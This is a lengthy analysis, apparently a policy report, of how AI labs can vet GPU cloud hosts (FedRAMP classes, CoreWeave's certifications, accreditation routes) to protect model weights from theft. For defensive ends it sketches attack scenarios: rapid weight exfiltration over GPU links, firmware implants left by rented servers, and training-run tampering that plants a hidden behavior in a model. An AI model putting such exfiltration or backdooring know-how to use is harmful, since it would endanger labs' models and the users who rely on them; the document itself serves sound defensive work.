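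Incident reporting is also limited, because an incident is reportable only if it affects federal customer data or is likely to. Providers must report the more serious incidents in a Class D service within 15 minutes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*. But if someone steals weights from a cluster with no connection to agency data, the host doesn't have to report the theft to FedRAMP. A lab therefore needs a contract with its own severity ratings, repair deadlines and duty to notify. FedRAMP's definitions let a provider agree to share its reports with parties other than agencies, so a lab can ask for the monthly and quarterly reports that agencies get.

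The rules on changes are also useful to a lab. Providers no longer need permission for a major change, but they must give agencies 30 business days' notice of a "transformative" one. Schellman's examples include moving to a new management system, which a lab would want to know about before it happens during a training run. Providers must report smaller changes within 10 business days after finishing them, and they don't have to report routine patches.

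The new vulnerability rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP tied them to a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that puts agencies on the same schedule. A lab reviewing hosts this winter will probably see packages in both the old and new formats.

### What a higher class means

FedRAMP defines a class as a "category of assurance", rising from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D. It tells companies on its marketplace that the classes show the depth of information in a package, not a product's "security level". It also says it doesn't determine whether a provider is "secure enough" for government use. FedRAMP's final material is milder than its May preview, in which it called the classes "unrelated" to a service's overall security.

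Assurance in this sense is about how much evidence a provider supplies and how often the provider renews it. Schellman says a Class D provider might have to recheck a measure every few hours and a Class B provider once a month. FedRAMP has said that a Class B service can be more secure than a Class D one. Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless describes the classes as representing "the level of security to be provided", a reading FedRAMP is trying to discourage.

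A provider's class probably does have some bearing on its security. Class D providers must use government-validated encryption for sensitive agency data, while Class C providers are only advised to. Rechecking a setting every few hours also catches mistakes sooner. A lab choosing between two otherwise similar hosts should prefer the Class D one, if the lab's own cluster gets the same encryption and checks.

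For now, Class D also relies on Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two types of certification. Rev5 works through the NIST controls one at a time, and FedRAMP's marketplace page describes it as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". The newer type, 20x, relies on automated checks of a shorter list of security outcomes. It is currently available only up to Class C, but FedRAMP (2026) plans to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. A 20x Class D provider will need at least four automated methods for checking each outcome and must keep 18 months of results. A lab would learn far more from those records than from a single assessment.

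### How classified systems differ

FedRAMP doesn't cover classified systems, and NIST's standards don't apply to them unless the responsible officials approve. Assessors of classified systems need clearances, because a list of a system's weaknesses may be classified. The authorizing official can also compare the assessment results with intelligence about current attacks, which a commercial assessor normally can't see.

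Monitoring is also more intrusive on classified networks. A Committee on National Security Systems directive requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and copy the files users handle, and to link all of this to a named person. FedRAMP requires only logs of important events. Many researchers would resent having their keystrokes recorded, but a lab could reasonably do it for the few people who can export weights. In an air-gapped region, the analysts who read these records usually have to work on the isolated network too, so the host needs cleared security staff around the clock as well as cleared technicians.

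The assessment of a Secret or Top Secret region is stricter, but it may give a private lab less information. An agency considering a FedRAMP service can read its authorization package, and the provider can choose to show the package to a commercial customer. A lab without clearances generally can't read the assessment of a classified region. It would know that an official accepted the risk, but not which weaknesses the official accepted.

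### What OpenAI's certificate covers

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization, now Class C, for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The announcement directs agencies to a scope document in the company's trust portal and doesn't mention training systems.

Under FedRAMP's boundary rule, the servers that answer agencies' questions belong inside the boundary because they handle federal customer data. These servers hold the finished models' weights in memory, so the certificate should cover some machines with weights on them. Most providers would probably leave their training clusters outside the boundary because they would consider the risk to agency data too remote. Someone who tampered with a training run might plant a hidden behavior that later corrupts an agency's work, which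 could be a reason to include the clusters. But the rule covers only systems "likely" to affect agency data, defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability, and leaves the judgment to the provider.

No public evidence shows that any OpenAI training system is inside the boundary. An agency can reasonably use the certificate when deciding whether to send its documents to ChatGPT, but a lab or investor shouldn't treat it as evidence that OpenAI protects an unfinished model from theft. The same caution applies to any host that advertises a certified AI service and also rents out training clusters.

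### Microsoft's GCC High

An assessment can fail because the assessors never get the information they need. This happened with GCC High, a more restricted version of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud for sensitive unclassified data. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, ProPublica, 2026) reported that FedRAMP's reviewers judged it harshly in late 2024. An internal report said a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" left the reviewers with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

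The reviewers' main difficulty was that Microsoft, after years of trying, had not fully explained how it protects data as it moves between servers. In a service this large, an email may pass through many machines, and an intruder could read it on any machine that decrypts it. Without a full account of the route, a reviewer can't tell how many such machines there are or who controls them.

FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway. ProPublica attributes this to the product already being deeply embedded across the government, according to Slashdot's summary, *Federal Cyber Experts Called Microsoft's Cloud 'a Pile of Shit'*. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica as saying that the approval came with "a kind of 'buyer beware' notice" to agencies. Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades as a computer scientist at the NSA, told ProPublica that the result was "security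 theater".

FedRAMP now describes its purpose as giving agencies enough information to decide for themselves. That is a reasonable division of work, but it doesn't justify this approval, because the reviewers didn't have that information. An agency with a small security team was unlikely to get an explanation from Microsoft that FedRAMP couldn't get. Microsoft may protect the data better than it explains it, but the reviewers had no way to know.

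FedRAMP also had little leverage, because it has no contract with providers and can't fine them. Its only real penalty is to revoke a service's certification, which would also hurt agencies that already depend on the service. A lab halfway through a training run would have little leverage over its host too, since moving 50,000 GPUs' worth of work elsewhere could take months, so it should get its questions answered before it moves in.

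One of the first things to request is a diagram that shows the path of the weights from GPU memory to storage, backup and deletion, and marks every point where they are unencrypted. The FedRAMP package may not include a similar diagram. Providers must document how information flows through a service, but according to Schellman, the new rules don't explicitly require even a boundary diagram.

### What standard monitoring misses in a training cluster

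A host with good documentation and a thorough assessor may still monitor the wrong things. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the main security standards, including NIST SP 800-53, with the design of a data center that one company owns and uses only for training. It concluded that the standards work well for the systems they were written for, which didn't include training clusters. A rented cluster is even harder to monitor, because the lab and the host each see only part of it.

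NIST's July draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes how AI data centers differ from the scientific supercomputers NIST has already studied and what new threats those differences create.

#### Traffic between GPUs

Most security tools monitor the traffic that enters and leaves a data center. In a training cluster, by far the most traffic runs between GPUs, which constantly exchange updates to the model. They use remote direct memory access, in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. This makes the exchange fast, but the data also bypasses security software running on the server.

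Inspecting all of this traffic isn't practical either. If each of 50,000 GPUs has a 400-gigabit link, the links can carry 20 petabits per second in total. At 1 terabit per second per inspection device, a host would need 20,000 devices, and every one would slow the training run. A single 400-gigabit link can carry 2 terabytes of weights in 40 seconds, so an intruder could gather the whole model on one server in under a minute and then look for a way to send it out slowly.

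The host can still record which machines communicate and how much they send, without reading the contents. Training traffic follows a regular pattern, so a server that suddenly receives data from machines outside its usual group should stand out. The cap on data leaving the site remains the strongest control. Guo and Tomlinson devote one sentence to rate limits on incoming and outgoing gateways for some high-security data centers and don't suggest a number.

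#### Management controllers and firmware

The management network reaches each server through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. Security tools installed on the server's main operating system can't reliably monitor the controller. Guo and Tomlinson cite known flaws that leak passwords, allow full remote access or let an attacker move from the controller into the server. Because the controllers share that network, one compromised controller may give an attacker a path to thousands of others.

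The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating this network as "Tier-0", the category for systems that control everything else. In practice, the host would isolate the network, restrict how engineers can reach the controllers, and monitor what it can. A lab can quickly check some of this by asking an engineer to show how someone logs in to a controller and from which computers.

Malicious firmware can remain on a server after the tenant who installed it leaves. The firmware that starts a server runs before the operating system, and an implant in it can survive a full reinstallation and a new hard drive. Guo and Tomlinson note that this attack becomes feasible when someone gets full access to a server by renting it as a bare machine, which is how many labs rent from neoclouds. A foreign intelligence service could set up a front company, rent a few hundred servers for a month and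 leave implants for the next customer. GPU memory poses a similar but smaller risk. If the host doesn't clear it properly between customers, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

To defend against firmware attacks, Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that attackers can't easily alter and that checks each piece of software before it runs. It can also produce a signed record of what started on the machine, which a lab should be able to compare with a list of approved firmware before it loads any weights. The check has to cover the GPUs, network cards and storage controllers as well as the main processor, since they all run firmware. The check also depends on the manufacturer having built the component correctly, and a lab has few manufacturers to choose from.

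#### Checkpoints

Checkpoints need protection from both loss and unauthorized reading, but operators usually worry more about losing a backup than about someone reading it. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards don't do enough to control who can read or alter checkpoints. It recommends that hosts treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strict access controls and checks that nobody has changed the files.

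Watching for large file transfers won't help much here. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures in these data centers as daily and sometimes hourly, and after a failure the cluster may have to read the latest checkpoint back into memory. An alarm on every 2-terabyte read would therefore go off constantly, and staff would learn to ignore it. A more useful alarm would match every read to a recorded restart and flag any that has no matching failure or comes from a machine outside the training job.

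Someone also has to be willing to act on the alarm. Stopping a 50,000-GPU cluster costs $100,000 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. An engineer who gets an ambiguous alert at night will be tempted to wait until morning. The lab and host should agree in advance on who can stop a run, and promise that nobody will be punished for stopping one over a false alarm.

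### Proposed standards

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an overlay rather than a new standard. An overlay adapts the NIST catalog to a particular kind of system by adding, changing or explaining controls. This one would start from NIST's high-impact baseline, which FedRAMP High also builds on, and specify what a host should do where a control depends on something a GPU network lacks, such as a point where a firewall can inspect traffic. The foundation also wants standard names and response plans for weight theft, checkpoint tampering and sabotage of a training run. Even the names would be an improvement, because FedRAMP's ratings don't cover a theft that harms a lab but no agency.

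An overlay seems the right choice, mainly because it is quick. Assessors already know the catalog, and a host with FedRAMP High authorization could reuse much of its evidence. NIST has written an overlay for scientific supercomputers and plans to build on it for AI data centers.

The current draft is still much too general for an assessor to test against. It recommends, for example, verifying every user and device continuously, building in security from the start and requiring human approval for critical actions. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. Comments closed on September 25, 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST documents also began as voluntary and ended up in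 government contracts.

A lab that signs a lease before NIST finishes its overlay will have to write its own into the contract. The lab can start with the host's FedRAMP package, extend the boundary to its own cluster, and add tests for management controllers, firmware and checkpoint access. The host may refuse some of these additions or charge heavily for them, and it would help the lab to know this before transferring its weights.

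## Which of these elements GPU neoclouds have

How much a lab has to add to its contract depends on what the host already has. Classified regions combine four elements: a separated network, an accredited building, cleared staff, and monitoring that an outside assessor has checked. None of the five neoclouds that are obvious candidates to host a frontier lab (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Fluidstack) appears to have a FedRAMP certification. CoreWeave has announced plans to run its platform in accredited buildings, but there is no public sign that it has started doing so.

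### The audit

The FedRAMP Marketplace includes services that are still working toward certification. In May 2026 its full list had 648 entries, and none belonged to any of the five. In November FedRAMP counted 557 certified services, and none of the five was among the additions from the previous 30 days. Spheron's *FedRAMP GPU Cloud for AI* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company that resells GPU capacity, found in July that no neocloud held an authorization. Spheron competes with these companies and has no authorization itself, so it has a reason to stress that nobody else does, but the marketplace supports its claim. All three checks could have missed a service that joined the list in late summer, so a lab should search the marketplace again before signing a contract.

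| Company | Separated network | Accredited building | Cleared staff | FedRAMP | Commercial audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Separation between customers documented; classified environment announced | Announced | Not public | Announced | Documented |
| Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Absent | Reported by Spheron |
| Fluidstack | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Absent | Not checked |

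A company marked "Not checked" for an element may still have it. Its trust pages, securities filings or job listings may document the element, and a lab should ask the company.

CoreWeave's network separates customers from one another but is not air-gapped. Each server in its managed cluster service serves only one customer at a time, according to CoreWeave's security page, and customers can create private virtual networks. A data processing unit (DPU), a small computer on the server's network card, enforces the boundary between customers. In the terms used for government regions, this is logical separation plus some separation of hardware.

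CoreWeave describes its data centers as fenced buildings with no visible signs, guards around the clock, cameras at each access point, biometric entry for employees and locked cabinets for hardware. These measures are sensible, and some match what a SCIF requires. But the description doesn't include a guard response time, a wall specification or any measure against electromagnetic emissions.

There is less public evidence about staff vetting. CoreWeave's job listing for a *Data Center Physical Security Specialist* in Sweden or Norway, who would regularly travel to other data centers, requires "a basic criminal record check" that complies with European privacy law. A foreign intelligence service would probably choose someone without a criminal record, so this check does little against the people a lab should worry about most. CoreWeave may check its American staff more thoroughly.

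### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show

Most neoclouds answer security questions with two commercial certificates, SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm. The host describes its system and controls, and the auditor judges them against general security criteria. The host can add criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists any exceptions.

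ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing a security program. A certification firm checks that the host assesses its risks, chooses controls for them and keeps reviewing both. Two related standards cover cloud services (ISO 27017) and personal data in public clouds (ISO 27018). Personal data has little to do with model weights, so ISO 27018 should hardly affect a lab's decision.

CoreWeave lists all four on its compliance page and gives the status of each by product. CoreWeave wrote in an article on its security design that its SOC 2 Type II report covered two products, Bare Metal and its Kubernetes service (Kubernetes is software that assigns work to machines). A lab that keeps its checkpoints in CoreWeave's object storage should ask whether the current report covers it.

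These certificates help a lab rule out careless hosts. A company with a clean Type II report probably removes departing employees' accounts, reviews its logs and fixes known flaws, because an outsider has looked for evidence that it does. But the host largely chooses the controls, and the auditor typically tests samples. If the auditor picks 25 requests for access to a data hall and finds a manager's approval for each, the approval process works, but the auditor hasn't learned whether an approved technician could smuggle out a drive.

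A rented building creates another gap. A SOC 2 report can exclude a supplier's controls, and often does when a landlord runs the building. The report then names the landlord but doesn't cover its guards and doors. CoreWeave requires its colocation providers, which rent it data center space, to "adhere" to SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout their contracts. This rule is useful, but adhering to a framework is vaguer than holding a current report on a particular building, so the lab should ask for the building's report.

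Neither certificate requires US citizenship, a security clearance, a SCIF or protection against emissions. Neither specifies which attacker a provider must defend against, a weakness the government's labels share.

### CoreWeave Federal and the Leidos agreement

On October 28, 2025, CoreWeave announced a new business, CoreWeave Federal, that would sell AI computing to government agencies and military suppliers (CoreWeave 2025). The company said it would pursue FedRAMP and other authorizations and was investing in the people and tools to get them. It had some public sector experience through its acquisition of Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training experiments.

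CoreWeave's federal compliance work was at an early stage around the start of 2026, when the company advertised for a "founding member" of a new federal compliance team. The job, *Federal Compliance, Security Technical Program Manager*, required at least four years of work on federal security programs, and CoreWeave preferred applicants who had supported IL4 or IL5 systems. It didn't ask for a security clearance, but applicants had to be US persons or otherwise eligible to see export-controlled information.

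CoreWeave's documents show little progress since then. Its list of compliance programs, last changed in March 2026, includes SOC 2 and the three ISO standards but not FedRAMP. On its federal page, CoreWeave still writes that it "plans to enter the federal market". Spheron describes the company as pursuing authorization at several impact levels. There is no public sign that CoreWeave has applied or found an agency sponsor. It may have done a lot of work privately, since a provider can spend a long time preparing before it appears on the marketplace.

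A cloud company outside the four hyperscalers can get further. Akamai, best known for delivering websites' content, announced that an independent, accredited assessor had confirmed its cloud as FedRAMP High Ready. That status is not an authorization, and the marketplace listed Akamai Cloud with no agency authorizations in May. FedRAMP's faster 20x process has so far helped AI software more than GPU rental. Its first full Class C certification went to Perplexity, an AI search company, according to Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (2026).

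CoreWeave's more ambitious plan is for classified work. On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) and Leidos, a large government contractor, announced a partnership to offer AI computing to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. CoreWeave plans to run its platform inside data centers with SCIF accreditation, which an agency has to grant. It would supply the computing infrastructure, networking, storage and the software that assigns jobs to machines. The planned services include model training, whereas classified networks have so far mostly run finished models.

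Leidos would do most of the work that is specific to government:

- support for accrediting the secure architecture
- cyber operations
- data engineering
- fitting the platform into agencies' own systems and delivering it to them

Amazon and Microsoft have shown that a commercial cloud provider can do this work, though it took them years. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) says that such a provider can't. CoreWeave presumably can't do it yet, but its partner Leidos can. Leidos has more than 50,000 employees, long experience with these agencies, and a division that already has a cloud service on the FedRAMP Marketplace.

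No site appears to be operating. The companies haven't named a building, an opening date or the computing capacity. The Next Web reported, citing a CoreWeave filing, that the arrangement depended on definitive agreements the companies hadn't yet signed. Deployment will also depend on what agencies need and what Congress funds. The companies didn't say in their announcement who would own the buildings, whose technicians would replace failed GPUs or whether those technicians would have clearances. A lab should ask about the technicians in particular, because Leidos could handle the accreditation paperwork while CoreWeave's or the landlord's staff opened the servers.

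Even if the plan succeeds, a private lab probably couldn't rent space in these SCIFs, because the companies describe the service as dedicated to government work. But the lab might benefit from the software. CoreWeave and Leidos say they will adapt the technology used in CoreWeave's most advanced commercial clusters to classified requirements. To run behind an air gap, CoreWeave's control software would have to work without outside connections. CoreWeave could then offer the same version to a lab that wanted an isolated training site, and the lab wouldn't have to pay for all the engineering. Neither company has promised this, so a lab that wants it should ask now, while the design can still change.

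### How neoclouds differ from hyperscalers

Amazon opened its first Top Secret region three years before CoreWeave was founded. Age is only part of the difference, and a neocloud would have a harder time than Amazon did even if it hired all the right people.

Neoclouds often lease their buildings. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had more than 850 megawatts of power in use across 43 data centers, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. The average is about 20 megawatts per data center, a fifth of the 100 megawatts needed for a hall of 50,000 GPUs. A neocloud that leases may need the landlord's permission to reinforce a wall, seal a duct or move a cable, and other tenants may share the loading dock. Accreditation then depends on a landlord that has no contract with the lab and may see no reason to close half its building for months. Hyperscalers also lease data centers, but they can afford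 to keep government work in buildings they control. CoreWeave says it is increasingly building from the ground up to control its "physical and financial inputs", which should help.

The neocloud also depends on outside builders and operators. Fortune (2025) reported in November that a developer had fallen behind schedule on data center capacity for CoreWeave. CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year, and the affected customer agreed to a later delivery. A developer who is behind schedule on a SCIF will be tempted to skip an inspection or hire an unvetted subcontractor. The neocloud therefore has to include the construction security plan, and extra time to carry it out, in the developer's contract.

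Neoclouds' security teams are newer and have shorter track records. CoreWeave says its physical security program draws on people from hyperscalers, law enforcement and "three-letter agencies", so it can hire experienced staff, but hiring them doesn't give it the ten years of test results and repair records that assessors can examine for an established service. CoreWeave's annual report also lists as an uncertainty whether it can fix material weaknesses in its financial controls. These accounting problems don't show that its clusters are insecure, but accreditation requires similar discipline in recording who approved what. Experience isn't enough by itself, either. Dudley and Burke found that Microsoft, which had far more of it, still couldn't give FedRAMP's reviewers a full account of GCC High.

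Having few customers affects a neocloud's accreditation. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for 85 percent of CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue. By the end of the year, no customer accounted for more than 35 percent. The Next Web put the backlog at $99.4 billion after the first quarter of 2026 and cited a $21 billion commitment from Meta, about a fifth of the total. A customer that large can ask for a more secure building and expect the request to be taken seriously, while a small lab may get the standard building. Until recently, neoclouds also had little reason to seek government accreditation because their commercial customers didn't require it.

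The way neoclouds raise money also affects security. CoreWeave expects to get most of its 2027 capital from customers' advance payments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026). Some of its bonds were yielding more than 16 percent, a sign that investors saw a real risk of default. A neocloud with many lenders has more to explain when officials check for foreign influence before granting a facility clearance. A lab also has to consider what would happen to its drives if the host defaulted and a lender claimed the hardware.

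The speed at which neoclouds build may be the hardest difference to reconcile with accreditation. CoreWeave added roughly 150 megawatts in about three months, passing 1 gigawatt of power in use in the first quarter of 2026. Accrediting a SCIF can take a year or more, and a finished 50,000-GPU hall left idle that long would lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue while its chips became outdated. A neocloud can avoid most of this loss by starting accreditation before it orders the chips, but it needs a customer that knows what it wants that far ahead.

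### What a neocloud makes easier

For a lab, the most useful advantage of a neocloud over an ordinary hyperscaler region is that it can rent an entire cluster, and perhaps the building around it. No other customer's engineers then log in to that cluster, and everyone who enters the hall is there for the lab. Assessors can draw the boundary around the whole site without working out which switches carry whose data. But a lab has to ask for this explicitly. CoreWeave's promise of one customer per server still allows shared storage, switches and management systems.

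Bare-metal machines also have less shared software to inspect. Many clouds use a hypervisor, a program that divides one server among several customers, and a flaw in it can let one customer reach another's data. CoreWeave says it has no "legacy hypervisors". It relies on the DPUs to separate customers, so a lab should examine the DPU firmware and find out who can change it.

Even on bare metal, CoreWeave's published division of responsibilities assigns the operating system, hardware drivers and intrusion-detection software to CoreWeave, and applications, data, encryption and backups to the lab. A lab that wants to keep CoreWeave's engineers out of the operating system has to change that division in its contract.

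The lab can also keep control of its encryption keys, at least for stored checkpoints. CoreWeave already lets customers supply keys for its object storage and planned to release a stronger option, Remote Key Encryption, to some customers in the last quarter of 2026. With this option, the main key stays in the customer's own vault, and CoreWeave's systems get a derived key that expires after a time the customer sets. If the customer withdraws permission, the derived key can't be renewed, but someone who already has access may keep that access until the key expires. Even a one-hour limit could leave enough time to copy the model many times inside the cluster. The scheme also doesn't protect weights in GPU memory.

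New buildings are another advantage. CoreWeave aims to have more than 8 gigawatts in use by 2030, and nearly nine-tenths of that was not yet in service in early 2026. It can still design many of those sites with a wide fenced area, few wall openings, room for shielding and separate routes for management cables. Some designs were probably already fixed, though, because it had contracts for more than 3.5 gigawatts by then. A lab that prepays for a new hall can make part of the payment conditional on the building passing its inspection.

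A neocloud has fewer services to assess than a hyperscaler. Azure Government's FedRAMP High authorization covers well over 100 services, according to Spheron. A training run mainly needs servers, a fast network, storage, a job scheduler and a login system. A small neocloud team could document those five properly, while a hyperscaler also has to keep evidence for databases and office tools that a lab will never use.

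Moving to a hyperscaler's government region might not solve the lab's problem. Spheron found that the hyperscalers had been quick to authorize access to finished models, but that dedicated GPUs inside the FedRAMP High boundary were scarce. Oracle was the only hyperscaler Spheron found that named its GPU types, the Nvidia A100 and H100. CoreWeave already runs GB200 and GB300 systems, which are one generation newer than the H100 and two generations newer than the A100. A lab may therefore have to choose between an accredited site with too few modern chips and a modern cluster it has to inspect itself.

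### Documents to request before signing

A lab about to rent a whole 50,000-GPU hall for a 90-day training run should ask for the documents below and get the answers in writing. Many hosts provide audit reports only under a nondisclosure agreement, as CoreWeave's *Trust Center* does, so the lab should sign one early. As an example, the last column applies the checklist to CoreWeave's public security and federal pages to show how much a lab would still need to ask.

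| Document | Answer that counts as a failure | CoreWeave's public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full SOC 2 Type II report and ISO certificates, with the products and addresses they cover | A badge or summary, or a report that omits the lab's building or storage | Status by product; full reports on request |
| The landlord's audit report, and the lease terms on entry and alterations | The landlord can enter without an escort or veto stronger walls | Landlords must adhere to SOC 2 and ISO 27001 |
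| List of every company whose staff enter the hall or connect remotely, with their countries | The host can't produce it, or lists only its own employees | None |
| Screening rules for each job | One basic criminal record check for everyone | That check for one post in Sweden or Norway |
| Diagram of the management network and all outside connections | Engineers can reach server controllers from an ordinary office laptop | None |
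| Firmware record for every server, GPU and network card | The host checks only a sample, or its checking system isn't finished | Full hardware checks in development |
| Design for encryption keys, with a live test of withdrawing access | The host keeps the main key, or access continues for hours | Customer-held keys in limited release |
| Sample logs of the host's own administrators, and the terms for reporting a theft | Logs cover only the lab's users, or the host reports only confirmed thefts | Log forwarding offered; coverage of its own staff unclear |
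| FedRAMP Marketplace entry, with its scope document | The host offers "aligned", "ready" or "pursuing" as if it meant authorized | Plans to pursue FedRAMP |
| Right to inspect during construction and refuse the hall | The host offers only a guided tour | None |
| List of lenders with claims on the hardware, and the rules after a default | A lender can remove drives before the lab erases them | None; securities filings may describe the loans |

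If the host has a FedRAMP entry, the lab should also check its "Third-Party Resources" tab, which FedRAMP added in November 2026. The tab lists the outside services within a product's assessment boundary and separates the certified ones from the rest. If a certified AI service runs on a neocloud, the neocloud should appear in that service's tab, and the lab can ask what the assessor examined.

A lab should give some failures more weight than others, because a host can fix some in weeks, for example by changing its escort rules, sending the lab more logs or letting the lab hold the keys. A shared management network takes longer to separate, and a landlord who won't allow stronger walls may be impossible to work around. The lack of a FedRAMP entry is less serious than it looks, since the certificate might not have covered the lab's cluster anyway. If the host refuses inspections, the lab should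 end the negotiations, because it couldn't check the host's other answers.

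## Accreditation routes open to a neocloud

A neocloud without a FedRAMP entry can apply for one, or seek a Defense Department or intelligence accreditation instead. FedRAMP will close its older process to new applicants in June 2027, and it hasn't yet written the rules that would let companies running their own GPU halls use the newer one. The military and intelligence routes stay open, but each requires a government customer.

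| Route | Sponsor | Time | Main cost beyond documents and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Rev5 Class D | A federal agency that wants the service | One to two years in late 2024 | Continuing evidence for about 400 controls |
| FedRAMP 20x, Class C and then Class D | None | About 20 months from December 2026, on optimistic assumptions | Automated checks |
| IL5 | A Defense Department customer | Three months for DISA's part, by an old estimate | Separate hardware and a link to the military network |
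| IL6 | A Defense Department customer | 18 to 24 months for software companies, according to AWS | Cleared company, cleared staff and a classified building |
| ICD 503 | An intelligence agency | No public figure; probably at least as long as IL6 | A SCIF and Top Secret staff |
| Inside a contractor's accredited site | The contractor's government customer | Depends on whether a suitable building exists | A share of the revenue |

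There are no good public cost figures for these routes. In January 2026, FedRAMP asked for comments on reporting assessment costs, which suggests that it lacked good figures too. As a rough estimate, suppose a neocloud employs ten compliance staff at $250,000 each and pays $1 million a year for assessors and tools. The total is $3.5 million, which a 50,000-GPU hall earns in about a day and a half at $2 per GPU-hour. Delay will usually cost far more than compliance work, so a neocloud should choose a route mainly by how long it takes and whether it can lead to a useful accreditation.

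### Rev5 Class D

Under FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path*, a provider can get Rev5 Class D only through an agency. The neocloud has to find an agency that wants its GPUs, write the documents and pay a recognized assessor to test the service. The agency reviews the results and authorizes a system of its own that uses the service. The neocloud then sends this authorization and the evidence to FedRAMP, which decides whether to certify the service.

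FedRAMP stresses in its sponsorship guidance that a sponsoring agency accepts risk only for its own use. That should make agencies less nervous about sponsoring, but the sponsor still has to do the first full review, which every later agency benefits from.

FedRAMP will stop taking these applications on June 11, 2027. A neocloud that starts in early December 2026 has about six months to find a sponsor, pass the assessment and get the agency's decision. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that in October 2024 final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes close to two. FedRAMP has probably sped up since, but the assessor and the sponsoring agency would also need to move quickly.

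FedRAMP also tells agencies to consider sponsoring a new Class D service only if the need is urgent and the provider is already close to its final assessment. It recommends that early-stage providers pursue 20x Class C now and 20x Class D later. This is good advice for a company that runs its software on Amazon's cloud, but a neocloud can't follow it yet.

FedRAMP opened a temporary Rev5 route that requires no sponsor, for companies that lost their sponsor or completed a readiness assessment between January 2025 and March 2026. The route goes only up to Class C. None of the five neoclouds had a marketplace entry in May 2026, so one would qualify only if it had met one of these conditions without being listed.

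### FedRAMP 20x and companies with their own hardware

Under FedRAMP 20x, a provider applies directly to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor. It automates its security checks, hires a recognized assessor and submits the results. An agency that wants the service must then issue its own authorization to operate (ATO).

The entry requirements are low. FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, which many neoclouds have, as the basis for a Class A application. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. Will reported that by November 3, 2026, FedRAMP had granted seven Class A certifications and one full Class C certification, and that nearly 100 products had started the process.

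According to *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a September 2026 request for public comment, FedRAMP designed the first three phases of 20x only for services that run on infrastructure with a Rev5 certification. This is an obstacle for neoclouds, because FedRAMP left for later the "rare services that operate their own physical infrastructure", which it proposes to call self-hosted.

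A neocloud that leases its building still falls into this category. The proposed definition includes equipment in a colocated facility if the provider is responsible for the physical infrastructure, an arrangement CoreWeave has in most of its data centers. Moving the control software onto a certified cloud wouldn't help, because the service would then be hybrid-hosted, and FedRAMP hasn't written the rules for hybrid-hosted services yet.

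FedRAMP plans to admit self-hosted services at every class in its Consolidated Rules for 2027. The wording "every class" implies that even Class A is closed to self-hosted services for now, although the general Class A rules contain no such restriction. A neocloud with a SOC 2 report has reason to ask FedRAMP whether Class A is open to it, since Class A would at least give it a marketplace entry.

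#### Who gets to discuss the new rules

FedRAMP proposed to develop the self-hosted rules in three rounds of meetings with providers. To take part, a provider must have a Rev5 Class C or Class D certification, run mostly on its own infrastructure or on a mix of its own and others', and have at least 15 agency uses on record. None of the five neoclouds is certified, so none qualifies. Assessors can take part only if they have worked for a qualifying provider in the past three years.

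Everyone else can comment on the published drafts. The 15-use rule is a fair way to find people with experience, but the participants will mostly be established providers describing their own buildings. They may have little to say about bare-metal rental or buildings where a landlord controls the loading dock, so a neocloud should send FedRAMP detailed comments on both.

FedRAMP also wants to reuse commercial certificates for the infrastructure controls wherever it can. This could save neoclouds a lot of work, because they already hold SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It would help a lab less, because the lab might pay for a FedRAMP-certified building and get much the same evidence about its physical security as the commercial certificates already provided.

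#### What followed RFC-0033

The comment period closed on October 9. On October 15 FedRAMP published RFC-0036, with detailed requirements for a pilot of 20x Class D, but only for cloud-hosted services, which run on another company's infrastructure. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, had earlier said the pilot would focus on hyperscale infrastructure and platforms, according to MeriTalk, so the companies with the most physical equipment now have to wait until last instead of going first.

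The draft RFC-0033 would have required cloud-hosted Class D services to run on Class D infrastructure. The later draft, RFC-0036, would also accept Class C, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Update* (2026), a summary by the compliance company Lazarus Alliance. If FedRAMP keeps this change, a neocloud could host Class D customers after reaching only Class C. RFC-0036 would also require providers to track foreign ownership, control or influence, and would let each agency decide how much to accept. A neocloud with many foreign lenders would have to explain them to each agency customer.

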